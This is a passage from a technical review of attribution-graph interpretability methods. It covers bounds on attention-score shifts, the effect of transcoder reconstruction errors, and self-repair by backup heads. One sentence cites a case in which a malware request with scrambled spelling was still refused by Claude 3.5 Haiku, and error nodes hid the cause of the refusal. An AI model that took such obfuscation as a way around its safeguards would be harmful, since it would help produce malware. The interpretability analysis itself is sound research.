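The bound on the effect of removing a feature should use the values vⱼ after removal, because the attention-routed effect is what remains after subtracting the frozen-attention effect from the total. In the earlier hypothetical head, the attention weight on the relevant position was 0.8. With attention frozen, removing the feature lowered that position's value from 4.5 to 4.0 and the head's contribution from 3.6 to 3.2. If the weight rose to 0.9 after the removal, the contribution would return to 3.6 and removing the feature would have no net effect. The odds of attending to that position would then rise from 4 to 9, so exp(2ε)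 = 9/4 and the tipping point is only 0.41. The claim about the feature is therefore much easier to overturn than the claim about the head, whose contribution can't become negative at any ε because none of its values is negative.

### The parallel with hidden confounders

The same mathematics appears in the marginal sensitivity model, which limits how wrong the weights in an observational study can be. *Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies* (2023) writes the model as a requirement that the ratio of the ideal weight to the weight used lie between 1/Λ and Λ. Setting Λ = exp(ε) and replacing people's outcomes with the values vⱼ gives the attention problem. Both problems are linear fractional programmes, and the solution to each has a single cut-off. Zhao and colleagues also state their limit as λ = log Λ, which corresponds to ε and is the most that a hidden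 cause can shift a person's log odds of treatment.

Their weights differ slightly from attention weights because part of each one is fixed. In the earlier example with outcomes of 10, 7, 3 and 0, their version gave a range of 3.83 to 6.17 for Λ = 2. If the whole weight can vary, as it can in attention, the range is 2.86 to 7.14.

The numbers represent different things in the two cases. The people in a study are a sample, so Zhao and colleagues also need to account for sampling error. A head's output has no sampling error because it is an average over every position the head can read. Λ describes a cause that nobody recorded, but anyone with the model's weights can compute the scores that ε describes.

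The two problems also differ in which weights are possible. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, show that the range from the fractional programme is nearly always too wide, because it includes weights that contradict the data. If half of the older people in a study received a treatment, the weights can't imply that two thirds of them did. In one of their examples with Λ = 2, the average outcome must lie between −0.27 and 0.27, but the fractional programme gives a range at least √(σ² + 1) times as wide, where σ² is the variance of the measured covariate. If the variance is 8, the range is at least three times as wide. They prove that adding one constraint to the calculation of each end gives the narrowest range compatible with the data.

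Their constraint does not carry over to attention, which has no population to match. The bound for an attention head can still be too wide for a similar reason. If only the query vector changes, by Δq, the score of position j shifts by Δq · kⱼ/√d, where kⱼ is that position's key vector and d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The scores of two positions with the same key must therefore shift by the same amount. The bound does not include this restriction, so it can combine shifts that no change in the query would produce.

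### Where the limit on the scores comes from

If a head reads a feature directly, one can compute the shifts exactly. In the notation used earlier, the score is xᵀWy, with x at the reading position and y at the position it might read from. Suppose the feature has activation a and direction u. If it is at the reading position, removing it changes the score of each position j by −a uᵀWyⱼ. If it is at a position the head might read from, removing it changes only that position's score, by −a xᵀWu. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) split scores into feature pairs a year before Kamath and colleagues did so for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied a six-layer transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and they also treated attention patterns as constant when tracing what the heads copy.

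The bound is useful when someone knows only the size of the shifts in the attention scores. This happens when layers between the feature and the head also respond to the change, or when a reader has a published graph but no access to the model. Someone who knows every shift exactly does not need the bound, because they can compute the new attention weights directly from the new scores.

A limit on size can come from the lengths of the vectors. The dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so if only the query changes,

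ε ≤ ‖Δq‖ · maxⱼ ‖kⱼ‖ / √d

As an invented example, suppose d is 64, the longest key has length 10 and the change in the query has length 2. Then ε is at most 2 × 10/8 = 2.5, well above the tipping point of 1.32 in the worked example. But if the change is nearly perpendicular to all the keys, with cosines no larger than 0.2, no score moves by more than 0.5 and the conclusion holds. The formula doesn't account for this because it uses only lengths.

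Subtracting the average key from every key before measuring lengths easily removes some of this slack, because a shift common to all positions has no effect. If every key is within 3 of the average, the limit falls to 2 × 3/8 = 0.75. If the keys change too, the limit needs extra terms for their changes.

Normalisation complicates both methods. If its denominators are frozen, as in an attribution graph, the exact formulas hold once the feature's direction is divided by them. If the denominators can change, removing a large feature usually reduces the stream's norm, and normalisation then enlarges everything that remains. On the query side, ignoring bias terms, this multiplies all of the head's scores by the same factor. If that factor is 1.05 and the scores span 10 points, the differences between them grow by up to 0.5, so ε is up to 0.25 even if the feature had no direct influence on the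 scores.

Layer normalisation also helps, because it keeps queries and keys bounded however large the residual stream becomes. Zhang and colleagues prove that, before the learned scaling, no entry of a normalised vector of dimension D can exceed √(D − 1). In the smallest GPT-2, where D is 768, this limit is about 27.7.

Rotary position encoding is easier to handle. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Removing a feature does not change any token's position, so the rotations are known constants. The exact formulas must use the W for each pair of positions, and removing the same feature may raise the score of a nearby token and lower that of a distant one. Rotation does not change a vector's length, so the simple norm limit stays the same. The version of the limit that subtracts the average key must use the rotated keys.

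### How tight are the published bounds?

Many published bounds use Lipschitz constants. A function has a Lipschitz constant L if its outputs never differ by more than L times the difference between its inputs. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the constant for softmax is 1/2 for a family of distance measures. Researchers had often assumed it was 1. The values measured in GPT-2 and Qwen3 were below 1/2.

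In the worked example with ε = 0.5, this means no attention weight can change by more than 0.25. The contribution can then change by at most 0.25 × (2 + 0 + 1) = 0.75, so it lies between 0.55 and 2.05. This range is 60% wider than the exact one and includes values above 2, which the head can't produce.

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) tightens the constant by using the attention pattern. If the two largest weights are p₁ and p₂, softmax has a local constant of at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). In the worked example, this bound is 0.35 and the true value is 0.334. In a large image model, the formula had an average relative error of 3.5%, compared with 85% for an earlier formula that uses only the largest weight. However, the constant describes only very small changes around the recorded pattern, so it has the same weakness as the first-order estimate.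 It is close to zero when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, but the head becomes more sensitive once its attention starts to move.

A bound for a whole attention layer is harder to find, because the scores are products of queries and keys that both depend on the input. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), standard attention has a Lipschitz constant over a limited region of inputs but generally not over all inputs, since the bound grows with the size of the input and the length of the text. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) gives a bound for a modified form of attention that grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the text's length.

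For standard attention, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves a bound on the local Lipschitz constant that grows with the square root of the number of tokens n. In BERT and GPT-2, the measured constant grew only like n^(1/4) on real text, but it grew like the square root on inputs designed to be difficult. If these trends hold, making a text a hundred times longer multiplies the worst-case constant by 10 and the typical one by about 3.

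Interval methods carry a lowest and a highest possible value for each number through the network. CROWN, a more refined method, encloses each nonlinear function between two straight lines. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi replaced CROWN's treatment of softmax with their exact solution and tested it on small image classifiers. For a model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the share of correctly classified images that they could certify rose from 20.3% to 77.8% at one perturbation size. With all ten digits and the same perturbation size, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Because the softmax step was now exact, the remaining slack in the bounds came from elsewhere. The intervals don't capture links between the scores, and separate worst cases may be impossible to reach together.

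Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attention head's most-attended token was certain to stay the same under small perturbations of all the token embeddings. Their own method keeps track of how queries and keys vary together. The last column below shows how often a search failed to find a counterexample, which is an upper limit on how often any valid method could certify that the token stays the same.

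| Model and layer | Zhang and colleagues | CROWN | Plain intervals | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 92.5% | 51.2% | 3.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2, first layer | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2, second layer | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 41.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 90.9% |

In GPT-2, the method is almost as tight as possible in the first layer but leaves a gap of 30 percentage points in the second. Beyond the first layer, it also relies on a sampled error estimate multiplied by a safety factor, so those results are not full proofs. The perturbations used for BERT-tiny and the smaller GPT-2 are also tiny, at 3–7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour. Removing an important feature may change the model's activations far more.

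### Many heads and many layers

The bound for one head is exact, but adding the bounds for many heads quickly gives a total too large to be useful. If 100 heads in a layer could each move a logit by 0.2, together they could move it by 20, enough to overturn almost any prediction. This total assumes that one intervention pushes every head in its worst direction at once, which is unlikely.

Depth is a bigger problem, because a change in one layer's attention alters the residual stream, which shifts the scores in the next layer, and so on. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) points out that a difference can double at every layer even if no layer's own computation enlarges it, because each layer adds its output to the stream. Twelve doublings multiply the difference by 4,096.

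Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with limits on the size of the weights so they could calculate a Lipschitz bound for the whole network. A model with 145 million parameters matched the accuracy of an ordinary one, but its bound was 10²⁶⁴. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160. They take this as a sign that the bound may be very loose, although activation size is not the same as sensitivity. Stricter limits brought the bound down to 10, but the model then predicted the next token correctly only 21% of the time, compared with 39% for the ordinary model. A bound calculated from the weights alone is therefore unlikely to support any conclusion about a large language model.

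Assuming a limit for every head prevents this growth by capping the shift at each layer directly. As another illustration (not a published result), suppose a path in an attribution graph passes through n heads. After the softmax divides by the new total, each attention weight can change by at most a factor of exp(2ε) in either direction. If everything else on the path stays as the graph describes, the path's strength stays between exp(−2nε) and exp(2nε) times its original value, and its sign can't change because attention weights are never negative. For five heads and ε = 0.1, the range is 0.37 to 2.7 times the original strength.

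The sum of several paths can change sign. Suppose one path contributes 3 to a logit and another contributes −1, and each passes through two heads. With attention frozen, the total is 2. In the worst case, the first contribution is divided by exp(4ε) and the second is multiplied by it, so the total is certain to stay positive only if 3 exp(−4ε) exceeds exp(4ε), which is true when ε is below (ln 3)/8, or about 0.14. With four heads on each path, the limit halves to about 0.07.

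These ranges are narrow enough to be useful, but they hold only if the assumption does, and a single ε for all heads is hard to justify. Zhang and colleagues examined two GPT-2 heads that previous research had identified as attending to an earlier occurrence of a repeated name. For very small perturbations, they could certify that the most-attended token would stay the same in all 60 test prompts for one head, but in only one prompt for the other. A failed certificate does not prove that the attention would move, and the second head attended as expected in only 36 of the prompts even without perturbation. Still, a shift too small to change one head's most-attended token may change another's. On an open model, a researcher can check the assumption for a given intervention by recording the scores with and without it, then comparing ε with half the gap between the highest and lowest shift in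 each head.

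## How much could reconstruction errors hide?

Error nodes carry the part of each MLP layer's output that the transcoder failed to predict. Because they have no incoming edges, they can hide both a mechanism and its causes.

### What an error node does to a causal story

Suppose feature A raises the logit of B by two routes, one through other features and one through a computation that the transcoder never learned. The graph shows the first route, but the second appears as an error node that pushes towards B and has no link to A. A reader will underestimate A's effect and treat the error as a separate cause. If the second route opposes the first, the reader will overestimate A's effect.

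In an extreme example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware that searches for passwords, but scrambles the spelling and capitals, and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace the refusal back to the words that triggered it. The prompt is very unlike ordinary text, which probably makes the transcoder's predictions worse. But Hanna and colleagues report that error nodes also block the important paths in many graphs for open models.

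### How large are the errors?

The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer research model has 10 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and an error of 21.7%. Such percentages usually compare squared lengths. If these do, a typical error vector is about √0.115 ≈ 0.34 times as long as the output being reconstructed in the first model, and 0.47 times as long in the second.

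Errors also build up when transcoders replace every MLP layer at once, so the replacement model for the 18-layer network matched the original's top token on only about half of the test prompts. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a similar finding by Gao and colleagues that reconstruction errors harmed a model's predictions about as much as cutting its pretraining compute to 10% of the original amount.

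### Completeness and replacement

These averages don't show how much the errors matter in a particular graph. Ameisen and colleagues assess this with two scores based on influence, the measure of unsigned, rescaled path strengths that they also use for pruning.

A random walk gives the same numbers. Start at the logit and step backwards, choosing each input with a probability equal to its rescaled edge. Tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so the walk ends when it reaches one. The replacement score is the probability that it ends at a token:

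replacement = I_tokens / (I_tokens + I_errors)

where I is the total influence of each group on the logit. The completeness score is an average over single steps:

completeness = Σₜ wₜ(1 − eₜ) / Σₜ wₜ

Here t runs over the nodes that have inputs, wₜ is node t's influence on the logit (the logit itself is weighted by its probability), and eₜ is the share of node t's rescaled inputs that comes from error nodes.

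If every node gets a fifth of its input from errors, the completeness score is 0.8 regardless of path length. The replacement score falls as paths get longer, from 0.8² = 0.64 if all paths have two edges to 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 if they have four.

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". For this prompt, the graph from the cross-layer transcoder has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while the graph from a separate transcoder for each layer scores 0.78 and 0.37. The large gap in replacement is probably mostly due to path length. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 edges with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. As a rough check (not a published result), raising each completeness score to the power of the corresponding average path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, which are close to the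 replacement scores.

A shorter path can be less accurate. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer graph has a long chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other, and the cross-layer graph collapses this chain. Ameisen and colleagues warn that if the original model also uses the long chain, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to the model, even though such shortcuts tend to raise the replacement score.

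Pruning lowers both scores, because the removed nodes then count as errors. For one acronym prompt, the trade-off was:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, 30% of the weighted input is unaccounted for. More than half of this is due to pruning, since a pruning threshold of 0.95 reduces the missing share to 13%. A researcher can recover pruned features by changing the threshold, but not the contents of an error node.

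### Why 0.61 doesn't mean that 39% of the effect is hidden

The influence calculation discards the signs of the edges, so influence does not measure causal effect. For example, if a logit receives +5 and −4 from two features and +1 from an error node, the error node has a tenth of the influence, but removing it would halve the logit's total input, from 2 to 1. If the logit instead receives +2 from a feature and +3 and −3 from two error nodes, the error nodes have three quarters of the influence, but removing both would not change the total.

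Thresholds can also make an error node's share of influence understate the effect of removing it. Suppose a feature becomes active when its input exceeds 1, and its input is 1.1, of which an error node supplies 0.2. The error node has at most 18% of the influence on that feature, but removing it would switch the feature off.

The scores are more useful for comparing graphs and for flagging prompts on which the method works badly, which is how Ameisen and colleagues use them. Even then, one measure of quality can improve while another gets worse. In a 2025 collaboration between several organisations to replicate attribution graphs, Shabalin, Piotrowski and colleagues fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' predictions differ, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The share of unexplained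 variance barely changed, and the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### Testing the fitted model with perturbations

Perturbation experiments measure effects directly. In the test with a rank correlation of 0.72, Ameisen and colleagues removed one feature at a time and recorded the fractional change in each later feature's activation. Few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no measured effect, or the reverse. Influence has no sign, so they compared it with the absolute size of the change. The correlation is therefore not evidence that the graph correctly predicts whether activation rises or falls. Nor is it evidence that the predicted sizes are right, since a rank correlation could be high even if every predicted effect were ten times too large.

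*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs for conversations, using features that can describe a whole turn instead of a single token, and tests the sign as well as the size of the graphs' edges. In 36,000 interventions, the sign of the edge matched the sign of the measured effect nearly every time, though the correlation in size weakened as conversations got longer. The test covered only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, so it could not detect a strong effect that the graph had missed.

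Ameisen and colleagues also compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original. They made the same change in both, with attention frozen, and compared the resulting changes in later layers' activations. One layer later, these changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At a cosine of 0.8, the error would be 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 even if the predicted change had the ideal length, so most of the error one layer later is in direction. Over more layers, the directions drift further apart and the sizes can become badly wrong. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, although they reconstruct ordinary activations better.

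A short derivation (again an illustration, not a published result) shows how this test relates to the error nodes. Write the real MLP output as T(h) + e(h), where T is the transcoder's prediction and e is its error. The local replacement model uses T(h) + e(h₀), with the error fixed at its value on the original input h₀. After a change from h₀ to h, the two outputs differ by

e(h) − e(h₀)

The test therefore measures how much the errors change when the input changes, along with the effect of freezing normalisation. An error that is small on the original prompt can still change a lot.

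*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* provides evidence that a transcoder can predict a layer's output fairly well and still be a poor guide to how the layer would respond to an intervention. The paper compares the Jacobians of transcoders and MLP layers. A Jacobian is a matrix of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open model, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3. The comparison includes directions in which real activations may rarely move, so the problem could be smaller in practice than 0.3 suggests.

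### A limit on the effect of one error vector

The derivation in this section is also an illustration. Let e be an error vector, and let g be the gradient of a logit with respect to the residual stream where the error enters. To first order, removing e lowers the logit by the dot product e·g. *DifFRACT* uses the same kind of product to compute how much an error contributes to a feature. If θ is the angle between the two vectors,

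|e·g| = ‖e‖ ‖g‖ |cos θ| ≤ ‖e‖ ‖g‖

With a gradient of length 0.5 and an error of length 4, the limit on the error's effect is 2.0 logits. Suppose that, according to a graph, feature A raises the logit of B by 1.2. The error can match that effect only if its alignment with the gradient, cos θ, is at least 0.6. The alignment is a sensitivity parameter and 0.6 is its tipping point, similar to a robustness value in a regression.

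For comparison, a random direction in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2 (2B), typically has an alignment of about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02. A random error of this length would move the logit by about 0.04, which is too little to undermine the claim.

That reassurance applies only to a single error. A model with 26 layers has 520 error nodes for a 20-token prompt. If each had the same lengths as in the example, their combined limit would be 1,040 logits. Even with random, independent directions, their contributions would typically add up to √520 × 0.042 ≈ 0.95 logits, not far below 1.2 logits. In a real graph, many of the gradients would be much smaller.

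Anyone who can run a backward pass can compute e·g exactly on the original prompt, so they don't need the limit there. The limit is useful when the error might change, for example after an intervention. In that case, one can replace ‖e‖ with the largest plausible length of the change in the error. The limit could also help a reader who has only the published lengths.

### Opposite contributions can cancel

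The limit applies to the error vector as a whole, not to the concepts inside it. Suppose an error vector is the sum of two hidden concepts, u and v, where u adds 10 to the logit and v subtracts 10. Removing the whole error would leave the logit unchanged, but removing only u would lower it by 10.

No measurement of e alone can rule this out, because for any u one can choose v = e − u. A bound on the hidden concepts therefore needs an assumption about how much they cancel. If there are only two and the cosine between them is never below −c, then

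‖u‖ ≤ ‖e‖ / √(1 − c²)

In the example above, two perpendicular concepts (c = 0) can each contribute at most 2.0 logits. With c = 0.6, the limit is 2.5. For u to contribute 10 logits, its length must be at least 20, which requires c to be about 0.98. The two concepts would have to point in almost opposite directions, which is unlikely if they are unrelated.

With more concepts, the vectors can cancel out even if each pair is much less opposed. A hundred vectors of equal length can add up to zero when the cosine between every pair is only about −0.01, so the assumption also has to limit the number of concepts. This result, like the formula, is a derivation for illustration.

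Simplifying a graph can make more contributions cancel. *DifFRACT* adds up contributions across positions, which preserves the total but, as the paper notes, can hide opposite contributions at different positions. When Shabalin and colleagues score a pruned graph, they add each pruned feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. If a pruned feature contributes +3 to a node and the error contributes −3, both disappear from the score.

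### Are the errors random?

The comparison with a random direction is useful only if errors behave like random vectors, and research on sparse autoencoders suggests that they don't. In 2024, Wes Gurnee called the autoencoders' errors "pathological" because replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction.

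*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed this, but also tried fairer comparisons. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and uniformly random directions don't reflect this. When the random changes matched this pattern, their effects were generally closer to those of the errors. In layer 6 the effects were nearly the same, though other layers differed.

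The errors may therefore be no more harmful than other natural changes, but natural changes are more harmful than an alignment of 0.02 suggests. If errors and gradients both lay mainly in the same 100 dimensions, the typical alignment would be about 1/√100 = 0.1, and the single error in the earlier example would move the logit by 0.2 instead of 0.04, which is still well short of 1.2.

Errors also vary predictably from token to token. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares dictionaries of different sizes for one layer of a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The size of a small dictionary's error on a token, multiplied by a constant, predicted the size of a larger dictionary's error on that token well, so larger dictionaries tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. An error that averages 11.5% can be much larger on the few tokens that matter for a particular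 answer. However, being able to predict an error's size does not show that the error is aligned with the gradient.

Larger dictionaries can learn some of the concepts that smaller ones miss. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others were only variants of features it already had. An error node can therefore contain a concept that would have had its own node in a graph from a larger dictionary.

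All of these studies examined sparse autoencoders. Transcoder errors may behave differently, because a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation.

### Graphs built from neurons

A graph built from the network's own neurons needs no learned dictionary, so it has no reconstruction errors. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers can study the neurons of modern networks directly instead of training a second model to untangle them.

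Arora and colleagues tested neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. They ranked the neurons by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activation. On 40 other pairs, they measured m, the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms, and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

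where "none" means that every neuron has its average activation. About 200 neurons were enough for a score close to 1. When the researchers instead averaged out those neurons and kept the rest, little of the preference for the correct verb remained.

They call this second measure completeness, but it differs from the completeness score of an attribution graph because its ideal value is 0. Both measures come from interventions on the original model, so a faithfulness of 0.9 means that 90% of the average preference survives, relative to the baseline. A replacement score of 0.61 does not support that kind of statement. The four tasks use simple sentence templates, though, and other behaviour may need many more neurons.

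General text prediction needs more neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer in a model that activates a few specialised sub-networks for each token, which raised its prediction loss by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a follow-up on 23 open models, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each model needs to keep the increase in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

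A graph of a few hundred neurons therefore leaves out many that contribute to the model's predictions in general, although they may not matter for the answer under study. Researchers can at least list the missing neurons and switch them off one at a time. Cancellation inside a node may also be less of a problem. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If this is typical, opposing concepts will usually appear as separate neurons.

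*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that graphs from pruned neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs from one widely used set of transcoders, when both kept between 10 and 100 units per token. But when the researchers kept the strongest neurons and trained a linear correction on their output, the resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than the transcoders did, even though its reconstruction error was larger. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. A smaller reconstruction error is therefore not always evidence that less of the mechanism is hidden.

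Avoiding reconstruction errors requires another approximation. When Arora and colleagues calculate attributions, they freeze attention patterns and normalisation, as in other graphs, but they also freeze part of each neuron's activation function. The function is x · σ(x), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and they hold σ(x) at its value on the prompt. If x is 2 on the prompt, both the real function and the frozen version give 1.76. If an intervention then lowers x to −1, the frozen version gives −0.88, but the real value is −0.27.

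## What if a missing mechanism acts only when another is removed?

Researchers often conclude that a component doesn't matter because removing it didn't change the output. This reasoning fails if another component takes over, which is common in language models and is known as self-repair. Self-repair can hide both components, because removing the first does no damage and the second does little until the first is gone.

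### When either part is enough

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a toy transformer. Two attention heads each output 1, and a function converts their sum x into the final output. The functions use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) makes an OR gate, where either head alone gives the full output. The function ReLU(x − 1) makes an AND gate, where the output needs both heads. In a third version, an ADDER gate, the second head outputs 1.5 and the two contributions add up.

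Let Δ be the fall in the output when some parts are removed. The interaction between parts A and B is

I(A, B) = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

| Gate | Δ without first head | Δ without second head | Δ without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Suppose a method leaves out both heads, and a researcher tries to bound their joint effect by adding the effects of removing each head alone. For the OR gate, the sum is 0 and the true effect is 1, so the sum is not an upper bound. For the AND gate, the sum is 2, twice the true effect.

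Testing pairs does not solve the problem in general. If any one of three parts is enough to produce a behavior, only removing all three has an effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the joint effect of a set is the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every group of two or more members. Ten components have 1,013 such groups.

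Researchers can also reverse the test. They start from a run on a prompt that calls for a different answer and restore one component at a time to its original value. In the OR gate, restoring either head brings back the full output, so this test finds both. In the AND gate, restoring one head does nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore run both tests and compare the connections each finds. They label a connection OR if only restoring finds it, AND if only removing finds it, and ADDER if both do.

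In GPT-2 small, the OR gates that Chen and colleagues found mostly link heads that do the same job, while the AND gates link heads with different jobs. The labels are reliable only if the two tests select about the same number of connections; otherwise, some ADDER connections get the wrong label. They also acknowledge that circuits with all three gates reproduce the model's output no better than existing circuits do.

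### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known case of self-repair comes from GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model has to predict "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the margin between the two names' logits is normally 2.57, and removing all three heads lowers it by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensate, and their direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

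Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's behaviour in the intact model can always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Such scores include the component's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing only that component. An attribution graph describes only the intact run, so it can't show what would take over if a component were removed.

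The eight backups don't all respond in the same way when the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Another helps six times as much once they are gone (0.31 instead of 0.05), and one more switches from hurting the correct answer to helping it.

Removing more parts can do less damage, so the effect of removing everything is not an upper limit on the effect of removing a part. In the same experiments, removing the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads support the right name when the circuit is intact and the wrong one when it is removed.

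Interactions are not always large. For a smooth network, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between one component and everything that bypasses it is at most

‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (maximum curvature)

where δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component's output and in the bypassing signal when one prompt replaces another. The curvature is that of the rest of the network, which may be as hard to bound tightly as a Lipschitz constant. However, four forward passes measure the interaction exactly for one pair of prompts.

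The formula helps explain why there is almost no interaction in some studies. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the removing and restoring tests ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On the name task in GPT-2 medium, where the prompts were less similar, the correlation was as low as 0.15. All interactions were also zero in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs. Researchers use such models to check circuit-discovery methods, so a method can pass that check and still fail on a trained model.

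### How much of the damage gets repaired?

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues measured repair on the name task in six Pythia models. They removed heads whose direct contributions to the margin added up to 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network made up for slightly more than the whole loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the margin still fell by 0.38 logits.

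They then removed about 0.8 logits while holding selected heads at their original outputs so that those heads could not respond. In the smallest model, this raised the damage from −0.07 to 0.73, so an ordinary removal test would have suggested that the removed heads did nothing useful. In the largest model, the damage rose from 0.58 to 1.02, so its backups still matter even though their net repair is smaller.

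Larger models do not always repair less. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing five induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain from induction, depending on the model, with the smallest losses in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large. Redundancy can also change during training. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), removing two heads of a very small Pythia model early in training did far more damage than removing either one. By the end of training, removing one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both.

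Self-repair also affects tests with frozen attention. It may explain why Kamath and colleagues needed to steer far fewer heads in the "Aunt Sally" experiment once they froze the attention of the other heads. If so, freezing attention can make an intervention look more powerful than it would be in the real model.

### Does the backup switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the usual picture of a spare part that wakes up when needed. They argue that some components always push against a signal in the intact model, and removing the signal merely releases this opposition. To test this, they varied the signal gradually. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, found the one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict, and moved those neurons' activations between their values on a true statement and its false counterpart.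 The contribution of another component r was roughly a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. If own were 0.5 and γ were −0.8, the component would lower the margin by 0.3 in the intact model and raise it by 0.5 when the signal is gone.

Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative, as the theory predicts for self-repair. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. This is encouraging for sensitivity analysis, because γ measures an interaction and can be estimated from a few runs. But the main evidence comes from one task, the components were chosen because their weights relate to words for truth or falsity, and the relationship stops being linear once the signal goes beyond full reversal.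 In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the pattern.

### Holding the backups still

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) takes its solution from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays intact, which identifies her throw as the cause.

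In a network, the researcher removes a set of components M while pinning some later components W, called witnesses, to their original values. If a is the original prompt and a′ the alternative, the effect is

Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

where Y is the output. Since nobody knows in advance which components are backups, the method averages over many choices of M and W. In GPT-2's name circuit, the ordinary score is 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups. With witnesses, the order reverses, to 1.16 and 0.60.

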